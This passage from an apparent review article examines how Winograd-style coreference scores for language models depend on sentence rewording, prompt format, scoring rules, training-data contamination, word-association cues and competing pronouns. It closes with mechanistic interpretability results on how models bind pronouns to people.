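Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, each proposed a rewrite of every sentence. The researchers checked the proposals, chose the best and corrected 433 by hand. They discarded 82 items because the original sentences had faults such as bad grammar, and left another 22 out of the experiments because one annotator doubted their quality. Three of the researchers then examined a sample of 100 rewrites. All three accepted 85, and at least two accepted 97.

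The annotators judged only whether the new sentence was grammatical and whether the blank came last. Their criteria did not include whether it sounded natural or whether the answer had stayed the same, although the earlier selection by hand should have caught the worst cases. Gevers and colleagues concede that some rewrites sound less natural than the originals, and that forcing the blank to the end produced many sentences of the form "the one who ... was". They do not report human accuracy on the rewrites.

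They tested ten models from three families, using the partial rule on the originals and the probability of the candidates on the rewrites.

| Model | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 69 | 58 | 11 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 72 | 62 | 10 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 68 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74 | 68 | 6 |
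| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 66 | 56 | 10 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 60 | 53 | 7 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 66 | 54 | 12 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 65 | 56 | 9 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 69 | 58 | 11 |

Every model did worse on the rewrites, and most lost a large part of their margin over guessing. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 28 points above chance to 20, and the smallest fell from 19 to 8. The three best models kept their order. Accuracy for Pythia, an older model family, rose with size from 54% to 63% on the originals but stayed at 52% or 53% on the rewrites, so the larger models' gains did not carry over to the new format.

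Gevers and colleagues also sorted the items by the kind of knowledge they require: physical, social, numerical, spatial or temporal. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 lost accuracy in all five. A few OPT scores rose; the smallest model's score on spatial items, for example, went from 56% to 61%.

The discarded items cannot account for the drops. Even if the original scores cover all 1,267 items and a model got all 104 discarded ones right, removing them would lower its original score by less than four points, and the smallest drop in the table is six. The researchers also tested whether models had memorised the originals, and memorisation does not seem to be the main cause.

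The change of scoring rule is a much more serious problem. The original score depends on the words after the blank, but the rewritten sentences end with the blank. Gevers and colleagues therefore had to change both the sentence and the words that the model scored, and either change could have caused the drop. They acknowledge this and propose more rewrites that keep the blank in the middle so that the original rule still applies.

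There is some reason to think the scoring rule matters. In probability theory, P(c | A, B) is proportional to P(c | A) × P(B | A, c), which is the product the full rule compares. Scoring the candidate after all the other words therefore includes the model's general preference for one name, which the partial rule leaves out. The match is only approximate, because the rewrite is a different sentence and a language model's probabilities for the two may not be consistent. Still, if a model favors the name "Samuel", or tends to repeat the most recent name, that bias will hurt its score more under the new rule.

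Gevers and colleagues consider the new rule better because the old one may reward a model for judging the rest of the sentence natural rather than for identifying the antecedent. They may be right, but if so, part of the drop corrects the old scores and isn't evidence of how well models handle paraphrase. The paper's conclusion that WinoGrande overestimates reasoning could be true either way, but its claim that the models are not robust to paraphrase needs to be tested with a single scoring rule.

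Scores on the original items can also depend heavily on the set-up. *WinoWhat* quotes the developers' WinoGrande score of 83.7% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but measured 66% for the same model. This difference of nearly 18 points is unexplained and larger than any drop in the table. For the largest Llama 2, the corresponding figures are close, at 80.2% and 78%. The developers' reports do not make clear how they posed the questions or which items they used. Gu and colleagues warn that Gemma models need a special marker at the start of their input, and published scores rarely come with such details.

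### Six versions of the same task

In 2019 the best score on the Winograd problems in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, rose from 64% to 89% when RoBERTa replaced BERT. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) suspected that a change of format had caused much of the improvement, so in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* they kept the sentences fixed and varied only the format.

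SuperGLUE marks one noun phrase in each sentence, and the model answers yes or no to whether the pronoun refers to it. The BERT baseline used this format and scored 64%, no better than always giving the more common answer. RoBERTa's developers instead used a program to find the other noun phrases in the sentence and had the model choose the most probable noun phrase. Liu and colleagues created intermediate formats between these two and trained RoBERTa 60 times on each, varying the training settings and the random starting point.

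| What the model does | Test accuracy (%) | Spread across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers yes or no, given the pronoun and one marked phrase | 80 | 4 |
| Answers yes or no, with the phrase put in place of the pronoun | 67 | 5 |
| Same training, but picks the candidate with the highest score | 86 | 6 |
| Also trains on the sentences with the other candidates | 77 | 8 |
| Also trains on the direct contrast between candidates | 77 | 7 |
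| Fills a blank, using the word-prediction layer it already had | 86 | 2 |

The test accuracy comes from combining the five best runs, and the spread is the standard deviation on the validation set.

The second and third rows differ only in how the model's scores become an answer. Suppose a model gives "Jim" a score of 0.45 and "Kevin" 0.30, and Jim is right. A yes-or-no threshold of 0.5 rejects both names, but choosing the name with the higher score gives the right answer from the same scores. Liu and colleagues estimate that multiple choice adds two to six points, although the gap between these two rows is 19. The test set has only 146 problems, each worth 0.7 points, so test scores are a poor guide to the effect of any one change, and Liu and colleagues rely more on the spread of validation results.

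On the validation set, switching from the first format in the table to the last raised accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT. Much of the leaderboard jump could therefore have come from the format, but not all of it, because RoBERTa still beat BERT when both used the same format. The benefit did not carry over fully to WinoGrande, where picking the best candidate did not help by itself. WinoGrande always supplies two candidates, so a program that finds candidates adds nothing.

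Most formats were also unstable. The same format could score anywhere from chance level to near the best results of the time, depending on the settings and the random seed. Reusing RoBERTa's existing word-prediction layer reduced this spread, probably because the model did not have to learn a new output layer from a few hundred examples. BERT did not show the same improvement in stability.

These models are long out of date. They were also trained separately for each format, so the results reflect both what a format helps a model learn and what it helps a model display. Prompting avoids the separate training, but researchers still have to choose a format.

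### Prompt templates for whole documents

Le and Ritter (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Robust Coreference Resolvers?*, tested two prompt templates on part of the OntoNotes development set, with the annotators' mentions already marked. In the question template, each prompt highlighted one mention, and the model had to say what it referred to. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 61 F1 with this template, below the 72 F1 of dcoref, a rule-based program from Stanford.

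The document template put every mention in square brackets followed by an empty label, and the model had to copy the text and fill in the labels with cluster names. The same model scored 81 with this template.

A researcher who tried only the question template would have concluded that a 175-billion-parameter language model was worse at coreference than hand-written rules. The template worked well on pronouns but failed on longer phrases. For example, in a news story about Bill Clinton, the model wrongly answered that "an affair with her" referred to Gennifer Flowers. The question is odd even for a person, since English speakers rarely ask what a full noun phrase refers to. The document template instead lets the model attach each mention to a cluster it has already started.

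However, some of the 20-point gain may have come from how the answers were scored, because Le and Ritter found clusters easier to extract from the labelled text than from other formats. Surprisingly, adding solved examples to the document template made the results worse.

The full test set shows the effect of another choice of format, whether the model gets the correct mentions.

| System | Correct mentions supplied (CoNLL F1) | Mentions found by dcoref (CoNLL F1) |
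|---|---|---|
| dcoref | 72.9 | 58.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 80.8 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 62.9 |

Without the correct mentions, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 62.9, and its lead over the rule-based system shrank from 15.5 points to about four. A trained system that received only the raw text scored 83.3. When Le and Ritter asked text-davinci-003 to list the mentions itself, it included "Nine years" and "January 1992" and missed most of the longer noun phrases, partly because it had not learned the OntoNotes guidelines as trained systems have. The 88.4 better measures how well GPT-4 could link mentions, while the 62.9 better measures how useful it would have been in a pipeline with that mention finder.

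A comparison of two smaller models suggests that skill with the format strongly affects scores. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat scored 27.6 with correct mentions. CodeLlama, a model of the same size and family with extra training on program code, scored 52.4, about the same as a Llama-2-Chat ten times larger. Code contains many brackets and labels, and practice with those seems a more likely explanation than a better understanding of pronouns, though Le and Ritter did not test this.

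### Format results from 2025 and 2026

There is little newer evidence on coreference. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o and a Llama model with several prompts on sentences with unambiguous antecedents. A Winograd-style question was a poor format for the task. Adding one solved example improved both models' overall results, which fits the jump in GPT-4's score after a single example in Han and colleagues' experiment. *Correct-Detect* also found signs that too much instruction lowered accuracy compared with giving none, so a longer or more careful prompt isn't automatically fairer.

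Outside coreference, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier work in which prompt formatting alone changed performance by up to 76 points on a set of language tasks. That figure is the worst case, so it doesn't estimate the usual error in a Winograd score.

Test designers have responded by fitting the format to the model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical knowledge in over 100 languages, compares length-adjusted probabilities for models without instruction training and searches the written answers of instruction-trained models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open family of models, follows Gu and colleagues and runs each multiple-choice test in two formats, then reports the better result. One format gives the options letters, and the other scores each answer as a continuation.

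### Can a format hide an ability?

Reporting the better result rests on the idea that a model may be able to do a task and still fail a test of it. Gu and colleagues have good evidence for this. Throughout the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, they tested it on MMLU, which covers knowledge in 57 subjects, and found that it had some of the knowledge before it could handle lettered options. For about the first 400 billion tokens of training text, it scored at chance when it had to pick a letter, but above chance when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the answers themselves.

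Later the order reversed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with the probability comparison. On WinoGrande, however, all 15 models in Gu and colleagues' main comparison got their reported score from the probability comparison, including Llama 3 70B at 84.1%. The fairest format therefore depends on the model and the test.

Andrew Lampinen has argued that models and people should get comparable instructions when their performance is compared. Human subjects in a Winograd experiment know that they have to find an antecedent. A model scored under the partial rule gets only a sentence with a name filled in, with no indication that there is a question to answer.

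The opposing view is that an ability which disappears when the format changes is of little use. Gevers and colleagues take this view of their own rewrites, arguing that the task is still to find the antecedent, so a robust model should overcome an awkward sentence. This argument is strong if the aim is to use the model, since a person who asks for a summary of a contract will not first work out which format suits the model's pronoun resolution. Picking the best of several formats after seeing the scores also tunes the test to the model, and some of the gain will be luck.

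The two sides are partly answering different questions. A good score in one format shows that the model has the information, unless the format gives the answer away or word associations are enough to find it. If the model then scores badly in another format, it does not use that information reliably. Le and Ritter's scores of 61 and 81 for text-davinci-003 are both correct, and only the claim that it could not link mentions better than dcoref turned out to be false. "Understanding" usually implies reliable use, so anyone who says the model understands coreference needs to justify discounting the lower score.

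But there must be some limit on which formats count as fair. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares the same questions in multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open form, and examines whether training on several formats makes a model's answers agree across them. If this training worked with little new material about the subject, that would be evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

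A check that takes less work is to include easy items in the new format. If a model cannot find the antecedent of "she" in a sentence with only one woman, its failure on Winograd problems in that format is not evidence about its common sense. If it gets the easy items right and the hard ones wrong, the format is a much less likely explanation for the failures. But the easy items must involve the same kind of mention as the hard ones. In Le and Ritter's experiment, the question template would have passed a check on pronouns and still failed on "an affair with her".

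## Checks for memorised items and accidental cues

A system can pick the right candidate in a Winograd problem without working out what the pronoun refers to. Its training data may have contained the problem, or a word in the sentence may happen to occur more often with the right candidate than with the wrong one.

The trophy sentence is a likely case of memorisation. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a RoBERTa model only the last few words, "because it is too large", and had it choose between the trophy and the suitcase. It chose the trophy, and when "small" replaced "large" it chose the suitcase, although either object can be large or small. It also got both versions right when only the two nouns were removed from the full text. Guessing would get all four right one time in 16. The full sentence appears on at least three websites, two of them in a 2019 web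 crawl that reportedly supplied part of RoBERTa's training data.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* gives this example of an accidental cue: "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast." "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a program could answer by counting how often words appear together. Pairing the sentence with a "slow" version doesn't help, because "slow" is associated with the school bus. A pair only rules out cues that stay the same in both versions, such as a preference for the most recent noun. Gender stereotypes can also act as cues.

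### How much of the Winograd set is in training data

In an early check, reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI searched automatically for word sequences that the Winograd examples shared with GPT-3's training data. The search flagged 45% of the examples, and manual inspection then confirmed that 132 of the schemas were in the data, though in a different format from the test. Accuracy was 2.6% lower on the unflagged examples.

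Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched four public corpora for test items from 82 datasets. They counted an item as present if all its input text appeared in a single document. According to *WinoWhat*, they found 58.2% of the Winograd set in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data behind the first LLaMA models, and about 30% in the Pile, which the Pythia models were trained on. They found no WinoGrande test items in any of the four corpora.

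These percentages are upper limits for exact copies, because the parts of an item could be scattered across a matching document. But the search misses copies with even slightly different wording, so total exposure could be higher. It also doesn't check whether a document gives the answer, and a Winograd sentence copied without its answer is as ambiguous as the test item.

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) instead judges overlap by how much it seems to raise a model's score. It too found more contamination in LLaMA's training data than in the Pile, on 12 of 13 benchmarks. For three benchmarks, overlap with the Pile produced no estimated gain.

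### Accuracy where overlap is low

Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, looked for similar sentences as well as exact copies. They split each problem into its two main verb phrases, such as "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy", and searched the training data for sentences with both phrases in the same order, at most ten words apart. They scored each match with BM25, a search-engine formula that gives more weight to rare words. For the problem about a man who couldn't lift his son, an exact copy scored 43.0, and a sentence about a box so heavy that the writer couldn't lift it scored 26.5.

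They then compared accuracy between problems with at least one match and problems with none. DPR in the table is a set of similar problems written by students.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy with a match (items) | Accuracy without (items) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | BERT | 79.2% (53) | 69.5% (220) | 9.7 |
| Winograd | RoBERTa | 91.7% (252) | 85.7% (21) | 6.0 |
| DPR | BERT | 86.9% (246) | 83.9% (318) | 3.0 |
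| DPR | RoBERTa | 94.1% (306) | 91.8% (258) | 2.3 |
| WinoGrande | BERT | 59.1% (220) | 53.7% (1,047) | 5.4 |
| WinoGrande | RoBERTa | 55.8% (317) | 50.6% (950) | 5.2 |

RoBERTa's training data contained matches for 252 of the 273 Winograd problems and BERT's for only 53, probably because RoBERTa's data included far more web text.

Emami and colleagues mark all six gaps as significant at the 5% level, but a standard chi-squared test on the published percentages and item counts gives p-values between about 0.11 and 0.35. RoBERTa's gap on the Winograd set depends on 21 problems, of which it got three wrong. All six gaps are in the same direction, so a modest real effect is still the best guess. If overlap fully caused each gap, it raised the overall Winograd score by about 2 points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa, and the WinoGrande scores by about one point each.

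Closer matches did not always help more. RoBERTa scored 2.6 points lower on the 236 Winograd problems with the highest overlap than on the rest. Emami and colleagues suggest that exact copies do not help because they leave the pronoun ambiguous, while a looser match such as "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" shows who was heavy. This is sensible, but only 37 problems were outside the high-overlap group, so the 2.6-point gap amounts to about one answer in that smaller group.

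Emami and colleagues also point out that the problems with matches may be easier. Situations that people often write about may involve more familiar knowledge, so a model could do better on them without having stored any particular sentence.

### Twenty-two leaked WinoGrande items

*WinoWhat* (2025) appears to be the most recent published check of this kind for a coreference benchmark. For each of the 1,267 WinoGrande development items, the researchers found the longest word sequence that also occurred in the training corpus. They then used OpenAI's o1 model to check whether the text around each occurrence contained the whole item. This can catch copies with stray line breaks or formatting codes, which a simple search would miss.

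A search found no items in the Pile and 22 in RedPajama, each appearing once, in an academic paper. None of the four LLaMA 1 models tested did significantly better on these 22 than on the rest, with one-sided p-values from 0.054 to 0.267.

But 22 items are too few to rule out much. If a model gets 70% of unseen items right, it would have to get at least 20 of the 22 leaked items right (91%) to show a significant advantage. If having seen an item raised the model's chance of getting it right from 70% to 80%, the test would detect that advantage only about 15% of the time.

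The leaked items are too few to have changed the overall score much. A model that would otherwise get 70% of the 22 items right could gain about seven answers by memorising them all, or half a percentage point on the full set. LLaMA 1 models lost 10 to 12 points when the researchers moved the blank to the end, and the largest Pythia model lost 11 even though its training corpus contained no copies. Exact copies therefore cannot explain the drop for either family.

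Other kinds of exposure remain possible. A text search misses paraphrases, and a developer may use benchmark items later, when training the model to follow instructions. The training data for Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT were not available to search.

### A leaked set and an unleaked set

To get around the missing data, the *WinoWhat* researchers took 100 problems from the original Winograd set, which many models have probably seen, and 100 from the WinoGrande test set, whose answers are private. They labelled the WinoGrande items themselves and rewrote both samples with the blank at the end. Averaging their results over all 18 models gives:

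| Sample | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, probably seen | 82 | 58 | 24 |
| WinoGrande test, probably unseen | 68 | 59 | 9 |

The models did much better on the original Winograd problems, but the advantage disappeared after the rewrite. Memorisation would produce this pattern, and the 15-point difference between the drops is a rough upper limit on its effect here.

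The actual effect could be much smaller, because the samples differ in other ways. The scoring rule for the rewritten versions penalises long candidates, and Winograd candidates are often phrases, such as "the city councilmen", while WinoGrande candidates are mostly single words. The original Winograd problems also contain more accidental cues, which the rewrites may have weakened.

### Tests on part of the sentence

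Elazar and colleagues measured accidental cues in *Back to Square One* by removing information that a reader would need to solve each problem. One version left out the two candidates, so the trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Another kept only the part with the pronoun. The model still had to choose between the same two candidates. If a problem contains no accidental cues, a model should do no better than chance on these fragments.

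They also changed the marking so that a system gets credit only if it gets both sentences in a pair right. Guessing has an expected accuracy of 50% under ordinary marking but 25% under pair marking, because both guesses have to be right (1/2 × 1/2). A system that always picks the same candidate for both sentences also gets 50% under ordinary marking, but zero under pair marking. In general, a system that gets a share p of the sentences right has a pair score between max(0, 2p − 1) and p.

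The model in the table is a large RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then the pair score, both in percent. The middle row leaves out the problems that human judges marked as solvable by word association.

| Test set | Full sentence | Candidates removed | Only the part with the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 89.7 / 79.4 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 64.9 / 33.9 |
| Winograd, without the marked problems | 89.5 / 79.1 | 58.1 / 34.4 | 59.9 / 25.0 |
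| WinoGrande development set, pairs only | 71.5 / 58.5 | 53.1 / 31.1 | 53.1 / 22.3 |

On the Winograd set, the full-sentence pair score is 2p − 1, where p is the model's accuracy. This is the lowest pair score possible at that accuracy, and it means the model never got both sentences in a pair wrong. It failed 28 of the 136 pairs, and in each of these it chose the same candidate twice, so changing the special word did not change its answer.

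On Winograd pairs, the model scored 54 points above guessing with full sentences and 15 points above with the candidates removed, so cues in the remaining fragment could account for roughly a quarter of the full-sentence margin. On WinoGrande, they could account for about a fifth. These are rough estimates, because a model may use a cue in a fragment but not need it in the full sentence. They also depend on the model's output layer. When Elazar and colleagues used RoBERTa's existing word-prediction layer instead of a new one, the Winograd pair score without candidates fell from 40.4% to 29.8%, close to chance.

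Elazar and colleagues also argued that the models had learned almost no common sense before fine-tuning. To test this, they replaced the pronoun with the correct candidate and had models that had not been fine-tuned choose the special word, as in "the trophy is too _", with "large" and "small" as options. The best model, ALBERT, scored 57.6% on Winograd pairs but only 20.8% on WinoGrande pairs. They trusted the WinoGrande result more because WinoGrande has fewer cues.

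A model can have a pair score below 25% and still have some of the relevant knowledge. If it gives "large" a higher probability than "small" in every sentence, it will fail every pair, even if the trophy shifts the probabilities in the right direction. ALBERT's pair score on WinoGrande rose from 17% to 53% after fine-tuning on only 2,000 examples. Elazar and colleagues concede that the model may already have had some of the knowledge and only needed training to apply it.

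### What WinoGrande's filter removes

Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to remove cues before anyone used the dataset. Crowd workers rejected problems that a reader could solve from the words around the pronoun. About 68% of the 77,000 sentences passed this and the other checks. A filter then removed problems that simple classifiers could solve from RoBERTa's representations of them.

In one removed pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" or "dull". The positive word goes with what he loves and the negative word with what he ignores. In another, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is weak or strong. A model can answer both by matching positive words with positive and negative with negative, even though neither example has two words that give the answer by themselves, as "racecar" and "fast" do.

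Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how clearly RoBERTa's representations separated problems whose answer was the first candidate from those whose answer was the second. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.42 after a filter based on individual words, and 0.12 after their own filter.

However, the filter cannot distinguish an accidental pattern from useful knowledge. If a simple classifier can solve a problem using RoBERTa's representation of it, the filter may remove that problem whether the classifier relies on a pattern or on knowledge. RoBERTa's low score on the remaining problems is therefore partly a result of the selection. Emami and colleagues add that problems chosen to be hard for one model may not be hard for later ones.

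The sentences that lost their partners in the filtering seem easier. Elazar and colleagues' model scored 78.3% on the whole development set but 71.5% on the 568 sentences that still had a partner. That implies about 84% on the other 699.

### Reversing the association

In the bodybuilder problems from Han and colleagues, word associations lead to the wrong answer. A model that linked "weak" to the frail senior and "heavy" to the bodybuilder would get both versions wrong. Under pair marking, GPT-4's score without a solved example fell from 80.9% on the original problems to 37.3% on the human-written rewrites. With one solved example, it fell from 86.0% to 68.6%.

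The published percentages fit a set of 51 pairs. Without an example, GPT-4 got both sentences right in 19 pairs, one right in 17 and neither right in 15. With an example, the counts were 35, 8 and 8. The misleading nouns could explain the pairs with two wrong answers.

Han and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original questions instead of reasoning about them. Their design cannot separate memorisation from word association, because the new nouns both remove the familiar wording and add a misleading cue. A third version with neutral nouns, such as "plumber" and "teacher", would help separate the two. If accuracy fell as far with neutral nouns as with misleading ones, the cause would be the loss of familiar wording.

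They tried something similar by prompting models to replace the nouns with general terms such as "PersonX" before answering. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the human-written rewrites rose from 62.7% with a prompt containing one solved example to 70.6% with this method. Llama 3.1 rose from 64.7% to 78.4%, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning alone raised it to 76.5%. Removing the misleading nouns therefore seems to help GPT-3.5 more clearly than Llama.

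### How much of the drops this explains

Memorisation and accidental cues can both inflate a score, but rewording the test affects them differently. Almost any rewording breaks an exact match with a memorised sentence, whereas a cue causes a drop only if the rewording removes or reverses it. For example, "racecar" is still associated with "fast" after a change of tense, so that cue would inflate the scores before and after the change equally.

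Memorisation seems to explain only a small share of LLaMA 1's 10-to-12-point loss on WinoGrande. Exact copies could account for about half a point, and similar sentences for perhaps another point if Emami and colleagues' results carry over. Most of the loss must have other causes, such as the change of scoring rule.

Memorisation could matter more for the original Winograd problems, where estimates of its effect range from two or three points to a doubtful upper limit of 15. But it does not explain Abdou and colleagues' results very well. RoBERTa without fine-tuning lost 12 points when names or nouns changed but only one when the tense changed, although either change would stop a sentence from exactly matching a memorised copy. Associations with particular names and nouns explain this difference better.

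Cues are also the more likely explanation for much of GPT-4's 15-point loss on the bodybuilder problems with a solved example, but that figure does not apply to the whole Winograd set.

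## Adding a second person to the text, and looking inside the model

If a text mentions only one person, a model can continue it correctly by copying the only pronoun, without tracking whom that pronoun belongs to. An experimenter can test for this by adding a sentence about a second person who uses a different pronoun. The original sentences stay unchanged, which avoids the awkward phrasing that complicates some rewording studies.

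Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, named this task pronoun fidelity. A text gives a person a pronoun, and the model has to use the same pronoun for that person later. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, use examples with a technician, along these lines:

> The technician was tired because he had slept badly. The technician promised that ___ would finish the repair tomorrow.

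The harder version has a sentence about a customer in the middle:

> The technician was tired because he had slept badly. The customer was cheerful because she had just eaten. The technician promised that ___ would finish the repair tomorrow.

The answer is "he" both times. The last sentence repeats the word "technician", so the task, unlike a Winograd problem, requires no judgment about what is plausible.

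### How much one sentence costs

Gautam and colleagues' dataset, RUFF, has over 5 million of these texts. It covers 60 occupations, each paired with another person such as a customer or a taxpayer, and four pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and the newer "xe". Up to five sentences about the other person can follow the introduction. The texts are all combinations of 180 final sentences and a small stock of context sentences, so they are much less varied than 5 million separately written texts would be.

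Two people, one of them an author of the paper, each filled in 600 blanks and made one mistake, scoring 99.8%. For most of the 37 model variants, the researchers put each of the four pronouns in the blank and took the most probable version as the model's answer, so random guessing would score 25%.

With only one person in the text, the best model averaged 95%. Accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she", and lowest for "they" and "xe". Many encoder models did better on "xe" than on "they". BERT-large, for example, scored 78% on "xe" and 60% on "they".

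Adding one sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Trinley and colleagues cite this as "34%", but the original abstract gives percentage points. A model that started at 85% would fall to 51% if it lost 34 points, and to 56% if it lost 34% of its score.

Decoder models got steadily worse as more sentences were added, and the largest Llama 2 scored 37% with five added sentences. Encoder models did worst with one added sentence and then partly recovered. One of them, MosaicBERT, scored 87% with five. However, the first pronoun in a RUFF text is always the right answer, so a model could get every item right by copying it.

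An added sentence also puts more words between the introduction and the blank, and RUFF has no version with a pronoun-free added sentence for comparison. Still, the errors suggest that the competing pronoun matters more than the distance. In decoder models, the share of errors that repeated the other person's pronoun rose to just under 85% as sentences were added, compared with the third expected if errors were random.

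Gautam and colleagues also report that in 74% to 93% of the errors they could classify, the model either repeated the other person's pronoun or reverted to the one it preferred without any context. These two categories can cover two of the three wrong answers, which makes the high percentages less striking.

### Newer models, German and step-by-step reasoning

Trinley and colleagues tested ten instruction-trained decoder models whose parameters are public: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion), Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion) and OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion). They left out "xe", so guessing would score 33%. The averages over the ten models are:

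| Correct pronoun | One person (%) | Second person added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| he | 90 | 71 |
| she | 82 | 56 |
| they | 64 | 49 |
| **All three** | **79** | **58** |

The average drop is about 20 points, smaller than in 2024, but the models, the prompt and the number of options have all changed since then. Individual models lost between 8 and 42 points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost the most, falling from 90% to 49%, and scored slightly below the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

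The effect also appears in German, where nouns and articles mark gender. For example, "die Tierärztin", a female vet, takes the pronoun "sie". In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) put such a noun in the same sentence as the blank, so a model could fill in the blank without looking at earlier sentences. Seven models chose the masculine and feminine pronouns almost perfectly from the noun alone, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the text included a second person. Most errors repeated that person's pronoun. Human annotators got all 600 of their test items right.

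Training in step-by-step reasoning helps somewhat. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models with versions trained further on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, mostly in mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy across six pronoun datasets rose by 31% in relative terms. However, accuracy still fell when RUFF texts included a second person, and most of the improved models were only just above chance on the datasets where chance could be calculated.

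Part of the gain came from learning to follow instructions, since five of the six original models had no instruction training. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, got worse on RUFF texts with one person. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not apply to the much stronger reasoning models of late 2026.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) scored six models on RUFF and two similar datasets, both by the probabilities of the pronouns and by the first pronoun in the text the model wrote. The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items. RUFF's main results and all of Trinley and colleagues' results use probabilities, so they are an imperfect guide to what the same models would write.

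### Three ways to choose a pronoun

Trinley and colleagues tested three mechanisms that could produce the answers:

- Binding: the model connects the technician with the stated pronoun and retrieves that pronoun later.
- Recency: the model repeats the latest pronoun in the text.
- Stereotype: the model uses the pronoun it associates with the occupation.

A model's answer does not always show which mechanism produced it. If the text introduces a technician as "they" and then a customer as "he", a model that answers "he" for the technician may have copied the customer's pronoun or followed a stereotype about technicians. Trinley and colleagues therefore looked for the mechanisms in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text.

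A direction in these activations is a weighted combination of the numbers. To test whether a model stores the technician's pronoun along certain directions, an experimenter runs it on a base text in which the technician is "he" and a source text in which the technician is "she". The experimenter then replaces the base text's values along those directions with the source text's values and lets the model finish. If binding works through those directions, the answer should change from "he" to "she".

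In symbols, with h for the activations at one layer, the swap is

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − M) · R h_base + M · R h_source]

where R rotates the activations so that the chosen directions become separate coordinates, and M is 1 for the coordinates to swap and 0 for the rest. Suppose that after rotation the base text has the values (3, 1) and the source text (−2, 5), and that the first coordinate carries the pronoun. The swap gives (−2, 1), which combines the source text's pronoun with everything else from the base text. R⁻¹ then rotates the result back so that the model can continue.

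The hard part is finding R. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed learning it by gradient descent. This method adjusts R in small steps so that the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) added a way to learn how many coordinates to swap, and Trinley and colleagues used this version.

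They built three diagnostic sets of 14,400 items each. In each set, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source text and the third predicts a different one, which is meant to isolate the third. They trained on 80% of the items and evaluated on the rest. The success rate is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted pronoun. The table shows each mechanism's rate on the set designed to isolate it, for the six smaller models. A full search would have taken too much compute for the largest ones.

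| Model | Binding (%) | Recency (%) | Stereotype (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 80 | 58 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 79 | 89 | 38 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75 | 84 | 69 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 76 | 78 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 70 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93 | 87 | 95 |

Most of these rates are well above the 33% expected from random answers, but the stereotype result for the smallest OLMo is close to chance. No mechanism is strongest in every model.

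### Why a simple text hides the competition

If all three mechanisms are active at once, the answer depends on how strongly each one favours its pronoun. Trinley and colleagues described this with a small formula. Each possible answer gets a score, which is the sum of the weights of the mechanisms that favour it:

score(a) = w_binding · [a = g] + w_recency(r) · [a = r] + w_stereotype(s) · [a = s]

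Here g, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype favour, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. To turn the scores into probabilities, we take the exponential of each and divide by the sum of the exponentials.

Suppose the weights are 2 for binding, 2.5 for recency and 1 for stereotype (invented values), and the technician's pronoun is "they". With nobody else in the text, binding and recency both favour "they", which scores 4.5, while the stereotype gives "he" a score of 1. The model chooses "they" with a probability of 96%. Adding the customer, whose pronoun is "she", switches recency to "she". The scores are then 2.5 for "she", 2 for "they" and 1 for "he", and the probability of "they" falls to 33%. The model now favours "she", at 55%, although the technician's pronoun and the weight of binding have not changed.

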